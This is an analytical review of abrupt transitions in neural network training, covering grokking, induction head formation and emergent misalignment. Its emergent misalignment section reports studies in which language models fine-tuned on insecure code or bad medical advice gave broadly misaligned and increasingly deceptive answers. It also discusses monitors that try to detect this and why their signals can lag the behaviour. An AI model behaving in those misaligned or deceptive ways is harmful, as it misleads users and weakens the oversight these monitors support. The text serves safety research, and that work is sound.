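Bi and colleagues point out that researchers have not put the physical accounts of grokking through a common set of tests. One useful test would be to copy a network in the middle of its plateau and train the copies on different random batches. If noise has to carry the network over a ridge, each copy has roughly the same chance of escaping at every step, so the waiting times should vary widely, with a standard deviation about as large as their average. If the network is moving slowly along a nearly flat direction or its weights are shrinking under weight decay, the copies should generalize at similar times, provided the batch noise is small.

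Halving the learning rate η gives an even clearer contrast between a slow but steady process and escape over a ridge. The steady process needs about twice as many steps. In the escape formula, halving η doubles the exponent, so a wait of 1,000τ₀ would become 1,000,000τ₀.

If the copies do generalize together, the next step is to find out what controls the delay:

| Explanation of the delay | What to vary | Expected effect |
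|---|---|---|
| Data close to a threshold | number of training examples | delay rises steeply towards a particular training fraction, more sharply in larger systems |
| Escape from a saddle | size of the initial weights | delay grows as the logarithm or a power of 1/ε |
| Weight decay | strength of the decay | delay is roughly inversely proportional to the strength |

Researchers can also look for the resting points of a recurrent network's activity before and after the loss drops, as Dinc and colleagues did. A change in the number or stability of these points indicates a bifurcation, while a slow region with no new resting point indicates a ghost.

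More than one explanation may apply to the same network. A threshold in the amount of training data could determine whether a network eventually generalizes, and weight decay could determine how long that takes. The crossing that Bi and colleagues found near a training fraction of 0.4 is evidence about whether a network generalizes. Forecasting the step at which a particular run will generalize would also require knowing which process sets the delay.

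## The sudden formation of induction heads

Grokking experiments mostly use small networks that see the same examples many times. In language-model pre-training, the best-documented abrupt change is the formation of induction heads. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. These heads form early in training, and engineers can roughly predict when from just two settings they choose before the run.

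### Two steps on a short sequence

If the pattern in the tokens A B C A B repeats, the next token is C. A transformer can predict this with two attention heads in different layers.

In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about that token. The position of C then holds both C and a record that B came before it. In the later layer, the induction head at the final B attends to the position whose record matches B, which is the position of C, and raises the probability of C as the next token.

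The circuit relies only on the repeat, so it also works on random tokens that never appeared together in training. It normally needs two layers, because the position of C holds no information about B until the first head has acted.

### What Olsson and colleagues saw in 2022

Olsson and colleagues tested successive checkpoints of language models, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The earliest checkpoints predicted tokens from their frequencies, and were no better at predicting B after A when the sequence A B had already appeared in the text. Induction heads then formed between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and the loss curve had a small bump in the same period.

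The models also became much better at using context. Olsson and colleagues measured this by subtracting the loss on the 50th token of a text from the loss on the 500th. The difference became sharply more negative in the same period of training, so the extra 450 tokens had started to help the models predict.

They also changed the architecture so that information about the previous token entered the attention calculation directly, which lets a single layer do both steps. One-layer models then learned to use context in a way they otherwise never do, and in deeper models the change came earlier. This is good evidence that the circuit causes the improvement.

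The window covers less than 1% of a run of 300 billion tokens, but the number of training tokens doubles between its start and end, so "sudden" is relative. Researchers usually measure the jump with the prefix-matching score. They show the model a random sequence twice and record how much a head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time. This score is continuous but still rises abruptly, so the jump isn't an artefact of pass-or-fail scoring.

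### A formula for the date

Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, looked for a way to calculate the date in advance. They trained 29 language models with 50 million to 350 million parameters in which the heads formed, and added six public Pythia models with up to 7 billion. For each, they fitted three straight lines to the curve of the prefix-matching score and took the point where the first line meets the second as the start of formation. The number of training steps to that point was about

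U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62),

where B is the number of sequences in a batch and C is the context size, the number of tokens in each sequence. Doubling the batch size cuts the number of steps by 23%, and doubling the context size cuts it by 35%. Each step then uses twice as many tokens, however, so formation comes later when measured in tokens.

The predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986. This overstates the formula's accuracy, because the correlation was calculated on the models used to fit the formula and because batch and context size enter both counts. When Aoyama and colleagues fitted the formula to 80% of the models and tested it on the rest, it explained 77–93% of the variation in the logarithm of the number of steps. The table compares the formula's predictions with the average of three runs at each of six settings.

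| Batch size | Context size | Steps by the formula | Steps observed | Tokens observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 15,600 | 20,300 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,600 | 6,700 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 2,800 | 3,200 | 53 million |
| 16 | 2,048 | 1,800 | 2,900 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 1,300 | 970 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 780 | 810 | 426 million |

The heads formed between 25% earlier and 58% later than the formula predicts. Random seeds explain little of this discrepancy, since changing the seed typically shifted the time of formation by only 2–16%.

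Model size had no detectable effect, though given the uncertainty in the fit, a model ten times larger could differ by up to about a third. The formula also leaves out the learning rate, which was the same in all 29 models Aoyama and colleagues trained, so it may fail at other learning rates.

### Text with too little repetition

Batch and context size determine when the heads form, but the text determines whether they form at all. Aoyama and colleagues describe it with two numbers. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the context. Reliability is how often such a token is followed by the same token as before. They trained 60 models on artificial text with different combinations of the two and found a boundary at roughly

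reliability = 0.156 / frequency^0.378.

If half of all tokens are repeats, the same continuation has to follow about 20% of the time, compared with about 89% if only 1% are repeats.

Judged by the prefix-matching score, induction heads did not form if the next token was independent of the current one, however much repetition there was. Grouping words into categories and making some words much more common than others mattered less, and helped only near the boundary.

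In natural text, more repetition made the rise steeper but had no significant effect on when it started. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, nevertheless report that repetitive text makes induction heads form faster. They estimated how much each training sequence contributed to a head's score in Pythia models with 14 million to 160 million parameters. Many of the sequences that contributed most were highly repetitive, such as LaTeX, XML and meaningless repeated strings. Retraining with extra copies of these top sequences made the heads form faster, and retraining without them made the heads form later. Adding or removing random sequences had little effect. The two findings are compatible if repetition mainly speeds up a rise that has already begun.

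### Steady progress behind a sharp curve

Chen and colleagues also tested whether special data arriving at the right moment triggers the jump. They found that useful sequences were spread evenly over training. When they replaced the useful sequences from steps 1,400–1,500 with ones from earlier or later in training, these also worked better than random text. The score kept rising even when they let only 5% of the sequences in the window contribute to the gradient.

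These results count against a rare trigger in the data, but they are weaker evidence about what happens inside the network. A shuffled dataset should produce an even spread, and masking 95% of a Pythia batch still leaves about 51 sequences, while Aoyama and colleagues saw heads form with batches of 16. A steady supply of useful data is also compatible with a critical point, just as steady heating is compatible with boiling.

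Measurements inside the models give more direct evidence of gradual change. In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) followed the strongest induction head in the billion-parameter model Pythia 1B. Between 0.13 and 0.54 billion training tokens, the effective number of directions in which the head's output varied rose from 2.6 to 27. The head did not yet favour the correct token, and at 1.07 billion tokens it favoured it only weakly. This early rise shows that a head is becoming specialized but doesn't show which function it will perform.

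Attention can turn steady progress into a sharp rise. Suppose a text has 1,000 tokens and the attention score of the correct one rises steadily while the others stay at zero. Because attention takes exponentials of the scores, the correct token's share of attention is 2% at a score of 3, 13% at 5, 52% at 7 and 89% at 9. A longer text delays this rise but does not make it steeper, so the rise is a crossover rather than a phase transition.

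### Nineteen quantities, of which three matter

In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) worked out the whole process by which induction heads form in a simplified transformer with two attention layers and an output layer. Its input is a list of N items, each followed by a label, and then one of the items again. The network has to give that item's label.

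They assumed that all weights start at zero, that each step uses the average gradient over all possible data, and that rotating the vectors for the items, labels or positions leaves their distribution unchanged. The gradient must then respect this symmetry, which leaves only 19 independent quantities, however many weights the network has. In experiments, only three became large, and together they form an induction head:

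- α makes each label attend to the item before it.
- β makes the final item attend to the label whose stored item matches.
- γ passes the retrieved label to the output.

With the other 16 held at zero, the head formed in almost the same way and slightly sooner.

Muşat and colleagues proved, under further simplifying assumptions, that γ emerges first, then β, then α. Untrained attention returns an average of the whole list. The correct label is a small part of that average, so passing it on lowers the loss a little, and the gradient for γ is proportional to 1/N. The gradient for β is diluted twice, so it is proportional to 1/N². Once β and γ are in place, the gradient for α is strong and the head soon finishes forming. For long lists, doubling the number of items therefore makes the head take about four times as long to form.

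This explains how a plateau can be followed by a drop without any setting crossing a critical value, much like the saddle escapes in the previous section. But in the simplified network, attention to the previous position develops last. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) found the opposite order in five sets of checkpoints from Pythia language models with 70 million to 410 million parameters. After 1.07 billion tokens of training, previous-token heads were clearly present but induction was still almost absent.

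Context size also has the opposite effect in the formula of Aoyama and colleagues, where longer contexts make induction heads form earlier. They discuss a similar conflict with another study and suggest that context size has several effects. In natural text, a longer context provides more tokens per step and more repeats, but also makes the right token harder to find. In the simplified task, a longer list only adds distractors.

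### Whether formation is still sharp at a billion parameters

Xu studied Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for each token. In Pythia 1B, the strongest induction head's attention to the correct position was 4 times its attention to other positions after 1.07 billion tokens of training, and 172 times after 6.3 billion. In a separate check at about 2.1 billion tokens, the highest ratio for any head was already 125, so much of the rise happened within one doubling of the training data. OLMo 1B's first public checkpoint is at 2 billion tokens. OLMoE's is at 20 billion, and its induction heads had already formed by then. The heads therefore form early in all three models, and fairly abruptly in Pythia 1B, but the checkpoints are too far apart to show the exact shape of the rise.

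Howe's smaller Pythia models developed induction over the same interval. It was almost absent at 1.07 billion tokens and strong at about 2.1 billion, the next checkpoint tested. The formula gives about 0.8 billion tokens for these models, somewhat earlier than observed.

Xu reports that attention sinks, which are heads that attend mostly to the first token of a text, jumped from 7% to 70% of all attention heads in OLMo between 117 and 264 billion tokens of training. This happened long after the induction heads had formed. In OLMoE, sinks appeared gradually, although Xu lists the same training data for both models.

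The ability to copy repeated patterns lasted longer than the heads that first provided it. In each of the three models, only about a third of the heads that were induction heads at formation or at the end of training were induction heads at both times. OLMoE's two strongest early heads almost completely lost their induction pattern. Someone who monitors particular heads could therefore mistake this turnover for a loss of the ability.

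### Looking for a critical point

Growing fluctuations and slower recovery from small disturbances would suggest a nearby critical point, but there seem to be no published measurements of either before induction heads form. To test for slower recovery, researchers could slightly change the weights of a future induction head at several early checkpoints and measure how long it takes to recover. To test for growing fluctuations, they could compare many runs that differ only in their random seed. They would have to compare the runs before induction heads start to form in any of them, because after that the runs diverge simply by forming the heads at different times.

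It is also unknown whether the rise narrows as models get larger, as it would at a true transition. Aoyama and colleagues compared its steepness across batch sizes, context sizes and amounts of repetition. The same comparison across model sizes would take little extra work, since the three-line fits already give a slope for every model.

The best candidate for a critical point is the minimum amount of repetition in the training text needed for a model to learn to copy. In *The Kinetics of Training*, Dong (2026) mixed repeated passages into the training text of small transformers. The ability to copy appeared in all 10 runs above a certain concentration of these passages and in none of the 12 runs below it. In Dong's fit, the rate at which the ability forms falls to zero as the concentration approaches this minimum, so the time it takes to appear grows without limit. That would be slowing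 near a threshold, although longer runs might shift the threshold.

Ordinary pre-training is probably far from this minimum. Aoyama and colleagues note that natural sequences of 1,024 tokens almost always contain repeated pairs. In their experiments on natural text, induction heads failed to form only when contexts were 16 tokens or shorter, or when they selected text so that only 30% of sequences contained a repeated pair.

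Dong proposes that the formation of induction heads resembles nucleation, in which a droplet forms in vapour once a rare fluctuation makes it large enough to keep growing. All the parts of a circuit would have to line up by chance at once, because a circuit missing even one part would give no benefit. In Pythia models, removing one part left a median of 17% of an ability, compared with the 50–83% expected if incomplete circuits gave partial benefit. This is good evidence that a finished circuit needs all its parts, but not that they came together by chance.

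Howe's experiments count against the idea that induction heads form through a rare chance event, at least in small models. Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers on an artificial language, varying only the random seed. Induction appeared 825–1,125 steps after the previous-token head. If it had depended on a single chance event with the same average wait, the waits in 30 runs would typically have ranged from about 30 to 3,900 steps. Halving the learning rate made the wait 2.27 times as long, close to the doubling expected of a steady process. Halving the batch size adds noise, which should have shortened the wait if the network needed noise to cross a ridge in the loss, but the wait became 2.35 times as long.

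### An abrupt change with a predictable date

Howe's 30 runs all acquired induction between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so the timing varied by about 13% either side of the midpoint. Dong used the earlier growth of previous-token attention to predict when six public models not used in the fit would acquire induction, with a median error of 5%. Dong could do this while the induction score was still flat. How suddenly an ability appears is therefore a poor guide to how well someone can predict its timing.

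Predicting when induction heads will form requires knowing what to look for. The average loss is little help, since their formation causes only a small bump in it. Aoyama and colleagues could fit their formula because induction heads had already formed in many models and researchers had a standard test for them. For an ability that no model has yet shown, researchers would have no earlier cases to fit a formula to.

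## Sudden onset of misaligned behaviour in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on a smaller, specialized dataset, and it can change behaviour unrelated to that dataset. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of flawed examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026), Betley, Warncke and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to selected questions unrelated to code 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the user had explicitly asked for.

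Some researchers call the onset a phase transition. Their evidence includes changes inside the model and changes in its outputs, which happen at different times.

### A direction that turns

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, simplified the problem by training very few weights. They used a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which leaves the original weights fixed and adds to them the product of two much thinner trainable matrices, B and A. In a rank-1 adapter, B is a single column and A a single row, so the adapter can push a layer's output in only one direction, B, by an amount that depends on how well the layer's input matches A. Truong (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*, reports that Turner, Soligo and colleagues found that models of several families and sizes learned the direction for misalignment over a narrow window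 of training steps.

One sign of this window is a rapid turn in the learned direction. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) repeated the measurement of this turn in *An Emergent Mirage*. They take the differences v_(t−5) − v_t and v_(t+5) − v_t, where v_t is the adapter's vector at step t, and calculate the cosine of the angle between them. On a straight path the two differences point in opposite directions, so the cosine is −1. A right-angle turn gives 0 and a complete reversal gives +1.

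This cosine can peak even when the model hasn't learned a new direction. When the vector hardly moves, random jitter alone can raise the cosine to between 0 and 0.5, so Rao and colleagues ignore very short differences. Bouncing at the edge of stability could also produce a peak. If the displacement changes sign at every step, it is on the opposite side both five steps earlier and five steps later, which pushes the cosine towards +1. Repeating the measurement with a gap of four or six steps would cancel most of this effect.

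The other internal sign is the gradient norm, the length of the gradient of the fine-tuning loss. It peaks when a small change in the trainable weights would change the loss the most.

### Order parameters for text

It is harder to find an order parameter for a model's outputs, because the model can write an enormous number of different texts. Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, had developed a method that doesn't require choosing a property in advance. It compares the probabilities of whole texts on either side of a training step. One of the distances they consider is

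D = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|,

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of text x before and after the step, and the sum runs over all texts. D is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no texts in common. Calculating it at successive steps and looking for peaks shows when the outputs changed fastest. In their tests on language-model pre-training, the date differed from prompt to prompt.

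This distance shows that the outputs changed, but not how. Arnold and Lörch (2025), in *Decomposing Behavioral Phase Transitions in LLMs*, therefore combined such distances with order parameters stated in plain English, which another language model scores by reading the answers. Each order parameter captures only part of the change. For example, if the share of misaligned answers rises from 2% to 20%, the distance between the yes-or-no verdicts is 0.18, but the distance between the full texts could be close to 1 if the model's style has also changed. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, report that in Arnold and Lörch's results alignment accounted for little of the total change and degraded last, after changes in style and persona had peaked.

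A peak in D is weak evidence of a phase transition in the strict sense, since any smooth rise is fastest at some point. Arnold and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any sudden shift in the kind of behaviour.

### The delay after the gradient-norm peak

Truong reports that Arnold and Lörch found that behaviour changed substantially later than the gradient norm peaked. This result matters most for prediction because the peak could serve as an early warning. Someone who tested the model only at the peak could find it still well behaved and wrongly conclude that the fine-tuning was harmless.

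We have no strong reason to expect the two dates to coincide, because the gradient comes from the fine-tuning examples, while researchers measure misalignment on unrelated questions. The delay could also arise without two separate transitions. Suppose the adapter's direction has stopped changing but its effect grows at every step, adding 0.05 to the log-odds of a misaligned answer, ln(p/(1 − p)). The last column assumes a test of 400 answers, the number Rao and colleagues sampled at each checkpoint they tested.

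| Steps after the direction settles | Log-odds | Share of misaligned answers | Expected number in 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7 | 0.09% | 0.4 |
| 40 | −5 | 0.7% | 3 |
| 80 | −3 | 4.7% | 19 |
| 120 | −1 | 27% | 108 |

The test would find almost nothing for 40 steps and then a steep rise, although the underlying change is steady throughout.

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, also found that internal change came before misaligned behaviour, or at the same time, in most runs. They fine-tuned four models with 7–9 billion parameters and, every 10 steps, measured how far each model's internal activity had moved along seven directions associated with traits such as harmlessness and power-seeking. In 20 of 24 dangerous runs, a monitor based on these measurements raised an alarm no later than the checkpoint at which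 misaligned answers passed 6%.

However, the amount of movement was not enough to predict behaviour. Two Llama runs had moved equally far along the main axis of change, yet one gave 4% misaligned answers and the other 29%. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all the weights instead of an adapter, the movement reached its full size by step 10 and so no longer indicated how far misalignment had progressed.

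### Sharp and gradual onsets

Steady growth in misalignment may look sudden in a count of bad answers, but a finer measure should show that it is gradual. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on secure or insecure code with five random seeds each and tested it every 10 steps. They counted misaligned answers and also measured the log-probability that the model gave to misaligned choices, which shows changes too small to appear in a sample of answers. The secure and insecure runs diverged after about 40 steps. From then on, the log-probability of misaligned choices rose steadily in the insecure runs, so the onset was gradual by this measure.

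The narrow skill developed earlier. The two groups of runs were already writing code differently before step 40. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) likewise found that a score for code vulnerabilities rose slightly before the scores for broader misalignment.

Schreiber and Goldstein saw a sharper onset in DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion parameters. For the first 8 of 40 steps, the model trained on insecure code was about as well aligned as a copy trained on secure code. By then it had learned at least 93% of the coding task, and its alignment then worsened sharply. When models were trained on bad medical advice, misalignment appeared much earlier, after they had learned on average about 39% of the task.

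Misaligned behaviour began at a less consistent step in Qwen3-235B, where the last safe checkpoint was step 24 with one random seed and step 12 with another. Part of this difference may be statistical. Schreiber and Goldstein count a checkpoint as safe if it shows no significant difference from the secure-code copy, so testing more answers could move the measured onset earlier.

A researcher who tracks only the overall misalignment rate could also date the onset too late. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) scored several behaviours separately and found that individual ones can change substantially even when the overall rate is low. The increase in deception was especially consistent across models.

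Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, compared misalignment with the fine-tuning loss instead of the step number. As the loss fell, misalignment in most cases rose smoothly, roughly following the logarithm of the loss. They also tried learning rates that restarted or cycled up and down, but found no run that was clearly better aligned at a similar or lower loss. The smooth curve is evidence against a jump at a critical value of the loss. Misalignment could still have risen suddenly over training steps in some runs, because the loss itself fell quickly in them.

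### Replications and larger adapters

Rao and colleagues tested the internal signs directly by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again, using adapters of rank 1 and rank 32. The model became misaligned, but the internal signs did not reliably accompany the change. The rotation measure spiked near step 200 of the first phase without a matching change in behaviour, and it rose and fell repeatedly in later phases whether the model was becoming better or worse aligned. Apart from jumps when they switched datasets, the gradient norm had only one clear peak, near step 200, which they consider spurious.

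This weakens the case for using either sign alone but doesn't conclusively refute it, because Rao and colleagues compared the rotation of the rank-1 adapter with misalignment scores from the rank-32 adapter. Their plot of gradient norms is also for rank 32, while the original finding concerned rank 1.

Rao and colleagues also used the alternating phases to test for hysteresis, which can accompany a first-order transition. At first, about 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model and protect it against the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when they matched the lengths, the second round made the model misaligned again. The apparent protection was therefore largely due to the length of the answers.

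Adapter size can determine whether misalignment appears at all. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code with adapters of different ranks. The share of misaligned answers fell from 10.4% at rank 1 to 5.1% at rank 32 and 1.3% at rank 64. When they trained all the weights, the share was about 0.3%, and checkpoints from that run showed no sign of a temporary misaligned phase.

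They argue that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn the coding flaw separately, so training strengthens a direction for a misaligned persona that the model already has. A larger update can learn the flaw without strengthening that direction. But the type of data also matters, since training all the weights on bad medical advice still produced about 22% misaligned answers. A rank-1 experiment on insecure code may therefore exaggerate a problem that full fine-tuning would avoid, though this isn't necessarily true of one on medical advice. These rates were measured at the end of training, so they show that full fine-tuning can produce misalignment, but not whether it still appears suddenly.

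### Is there a critical point?

At a true phase transition, the change should become sharper as the system grows. Existing comparisons across model sizes mostly measure how severe misalignment is rather than how sharply it appears. Across 13 models, Schreiber and Goldstein found a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity, driven by models with more than 200 billion parameters. Drake and Eberstadt found a high rate of misalignment with rank-1 adapters at 32 billion parameters but not at 7 or 14 billion.

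No published work seems to have measured whether the onset takes up a smaller share of training in larger models. Such a comparison would have to use the same data and a fine-grained score, and adjust the learning rate so that the models learned the narrow task at similar speeds. Otherwise, a large model could appear to change more abruptly only because it learned faster.

The share of flawed examples in the training data is a more natural control parameter than training time. Drake and Eberstadt cite experiments from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* in which GPT-4o became misaligned when about 75% of the code examples were flawed, but only about 25% of the examples had to be flawed for health advice. If these thresholds are critical points, misalignment should take increasingly long to appear as the share of flawed examples falls towards them. Several long runs just above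 each threshold would test this. They would also show whether the threshold moves with longer training. If it does, it might only reflect when the original runs stopped.

Truong proposes a general theory that would explain the delay between the gradient-norm peak and the change in behaviour. It treats training as a process driven by constant random noise, with a long-run distribution over possible weights. It also supposes that misalignment sets in when the influence of the model's internal representation of itself, κ, passes a threshold. The proposed delay is proportional to

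(1/κ) ln N,

where N is the number of basic representations the model uses. Truong presents this as a conjecture, without a derivation or new data, and lists measuring κ in current language models as an open problem. The assumption of a long-run distribution is also a poor fit for fine-tuning, which may last only 40 steps and end long before the weights could settle into one.

The conjecture is testable because it implies that the delay should depend on the adapter's rank and grow with the logarithm of the model's capability. Measuring the delay at several ranks and model sizes would be useful even if the theory is wrong, because a forecaster who sees the gradient norm peak can't say when the behaviour will change without knowing how long the delay usually is.

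## Warning signals, forecasts and the spacing of tests

Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as intended, would like to predict changes such as emergent misalignment early enough to act. One speculative proposal extends the critical brain hypothesis, the idea that the brain operates near a continuous phase transition, to language models. Near such a transition, a small change has a large effect. Developers could watch for "critical windows" during training and concentrate on teaching good behaviour during them. Regularization, such as weight decay, would then move the model out of the critical window.

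The proposal leads to several predictions that experiments could check.

| Prediction | Closest evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Correlations inside a model reach further in deeper models | Networks at the order-chaos boundary behave this way, but the evidence comes from untrained ones |
| Just before a new ability appears, the sizes of activity bursts follow a power law with an exponent of about 1.5 | Ghavasieh and colleagues measured such bursts, again in untrained networks |
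| Fine-tuning inside a critical window needs 10–100 times less feedback than fine-tuning afterwards | No published test seems to exist |

The whole plan depends on the prediction about fine-tuning. Kwok and colleagues found that small changes to the weights matter far more early in training, but this sensitivity faded from the start and did not peak around the time a new ability appeared. An exponent near 1.5 would be weak evidence by itself, since random walks produce similar exponents.

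Detecting the windows is another problem. Suggested triggers include a spike or a flattening in the curvature of the loss. But training at the edge of stability holds the sharpness near its limit for long periods, and language models have downward-curving directions for most of training, so a simple curvature trigger could fire almost all the time.

Monitoring a warning signal takes few resources, so developers lose little by doing it even if training is not near a critical point. They lose more if they act on a false alarm, because switching the training data takes time away from ordinary training. If the model really were unusually sensitive, any flaws in the new data would also have an unusually large effect. The plan therefore needs a signal that moves before a change and stays steady otherwise.

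### The same two batches in both orders

Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, tested a signal called the commutator defect. Starting from the current weights, the program takes one gradient step on batch A and then one on batch B. It then returns to the same starting weights and takes the steps in the opposite order. If the results are θ_AB and θ_BA, the defect is

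D = ‖θ_AB − θ_BA‖ / (‖ηg_A‖ ‖ηg_B‖),

where η is the step size, g_A and g_B are the gradients at the starting weights, and the double bars denote length. If each batch's loss had the same slope everywhere, the order wouldn't matter and D would be zero. Where the slopes vary, the first step changes the gradient for the second. Xu therefore uses D as a measure of curvature that doesn't require computing the Hessian.

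However, D can rise even if the curvature stays the same. Suppose a network has a single weight w, and its losses on the two batches are ½a(w + 1)² and ½b(w − 1)². The two orders then lead to weights that differ by 2η²ab, and

D = 2/(|w + 1| |w − 1|).

The curvatures a and b cancel. When w moves from 10 to 3, D rises twelvefold, from 0.020 to 0.25, only because the gradients shrink. In a network with many weights, the cancellation isn't exact, and the curvature may shrink along with the gradients. But part of any rise in D could occur just because the network has fitted its training data, which by definition happens before grokking.

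### A fitted law for the lead time

For each reading, Xu takes the median of D over five pairs of batches. The alarm goes off at the first reading above 20 that is more than ten times the baseline, the median of the first three readings. Each pair takes four gradient computations, so a reading every 100 steps adds roughly 20% to the computation needed for training, and one every 500 steps adds about 4%.

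In one of the two tasks, SCAN, the network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. In the other, Dyck, it gives the depth of nesting at each position in a string of parentheses. The transformers had about 1.5 million parameters for SCAN and 150,000 for Dyck. Xu counted a network as having generalized once it scored at least 98% on new examples in three tests in a row. On SCAN, 12 of 13 runs generalized. The alarm came before generalization in 11 of those 12 runs and never came in the remaining one. On Dyck, 15 of 16 runs generalized, all 15 after an alarm.

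For the 11 SCAN runs, Xu fitted the law

lead time = 0.149 × t^1.18,

where t is the step at which the network generalizes. The table compares it with seven of the runs.

| Learning rate | Alarm | Generalization | Actual lead | Lead by the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 800 | 1,700 | 900 | 970 |
| 0.0005 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 800 | 1,030 |
| 0.0005 | 1,500 | 4,000 | 2,500 | 2,650 |
| 0.0005 | 1,500 | 16,000 | 14,500 | 13,600 |
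| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 7,200 | 6,200 | 5,300 |
| 0.00005 | 1,000 | 14,500 | 13,500 | 12,100 |
| 0.00001 | 3,000 | 115,000 | 112,000 | 140,000 |

The law describes most runs fairly well, but for the slowest one it gives a lead longer than the run itself. It would do the same for any run that takes more than about 39,000 steps to generalize. No law with an exponent above 1 can hold for arbitrarily long runs, because the lead can't exceed t.

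The law also can't forecast when a network will generalize, because that time is one of its inputs. Working backwards from the alarm doesn't solve this. According to the law, an alarm at step 1,000 means the network will generalize at about step 2,600 or about step 33,000, but the three networks with an alarm at that step generalized at steps 1,800, 7,200 and 14,500. No value of t in the law gives an alarm at step 3,000, which is when the slowest run had its alarm.

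More simply, the alarm came between steps 700 and 3,000 regardless of when the network generalized. If we assume it always comes at step 1,500, we predict all 11 leads to within 1,500 steps. This also explains why the fitted power law has an exponent above 1, because a lead equal to t minus a constant takes up a growing share of t in longer runs. An alarm that comes early in every run is little help in predicting when the network will generalize, though Xu treats the long leads in slow runs as an advantage, since the alarm came within the first 3% of the slowest run.

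The leads also depend on the definition of generalization. In another analysis, Xu defined it as occurring at the first test with at least 95% accuracy. For the same learning rates and seeds, the leads on SCAN fell from 5,300–6,200 steps to 1,500–2,300, and those on Dyck from 2,700–7,300 to 400–1,200.

### Runs in which nothing follows

An alarm is useful only if it goes off less often when no change is coming than when one is. Xu reports no false positives in six control runs without weight decay, but this means that none of the runs generalized, not that the alarm never went off.

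Evidence from modular arithmetic suggests it might not have. In *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), Xu trained transformers on six operations, four of which led to grokking. At the standard learning rate, the defect rose 600–1,600 steps before those networks generalized. But it also grew 30–50-fold for the other two operations, well past the tenfold condition. The alarm would have sounded for them too, unless the defect stayed below the floor of 20.

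Training accuracy is a natural signal to compare with the defect. It always reaches a high level before grokking, and engineers already measure it. The defect is worth the extra computation only if it distinguishes networks that will generalize from those that have merely memorized the training data.

Xu also changed the training process to test whether the defect plays a causal role. One intervention restricted each update to the few directions in which a normal run had mainly moved. This prevented grokking in modular arithmetic and delayed it on SCAN and Dyck. The result is weak evidence about the defect, because restricting updates to a few directions could slow learning for many reasons.

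Raising the defect had mixed effects. In modular arithmetic it made no difference. On Dyck, a single push along the direction of the defect cut the time to generalization from about 2,900 steps to 1,500. On SCAN, such a push stopped the network from generalizing within its training budget. Milder noise seemed to speed up generalization on SCAN, but the difference could be ordinary variation between runs. The network generalized at about step 8,500 with the noise and at 9,500–17,500 without it, while unmodified networks with the same learning rate had taken only 6,500–7,200 steps in the main experiment.

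### A critical point in the probe

Yang (2026), in *Feature Lottery?*, derives a warning signal from an actual critical point. A small probe describes a network's internal activity as K round clusters. It adjusts their centres and a shared precision β, which is 1 divided by the variance of each cluster. The probe learns alongside the network without affecting it. When all the centres are at the same point, the curvature of the probe's loss in the direction that separates them is

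(β/K)(1 − βσ²),

where σ² is the variance of the network's activity along its most variable direction. The curvature becomes negative when β exceeds β_c = 1/σ², and the centres then move apart. At that point the clusters have become narrower than the spread of the activity, so a single one no longer describes it well.

This is a continuous transition with β/β_c as its control parameter, but it takes place in the probe, so the network doesn't have to gain any ability when β crosses β_c. In 15 runs on modular addition, β crossed β_c within the first 34–60 steps. Twelve of the networks later generalized, after 1,250 to 38,150 steps on average, depending on the settings. The other three, trained without weight decay, had also crossed β_c but had not generalized by step 50,000, so the crossing didn't distinguish the networks that generalized from those that didn't.

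Yang interprets the crossing as the moment when a network becomes eligible to generalize, after which weight decay determines the wait. The wait rose from about 8,900 steps at a weight decay strength of 1 to about 147,000 at 0.1, roughly in proportion to the strength raised to the power −1.23. This relation can be used for forecasting, but it relies on a setting that engineers choose before training, as does the formula for induction heads, and doesn't require the probe. The long waits also show that 50,000 steps were too few to establish that networks without weight decay never generalize, because networks with a strength of 0.1 would not have generalized in that time either.

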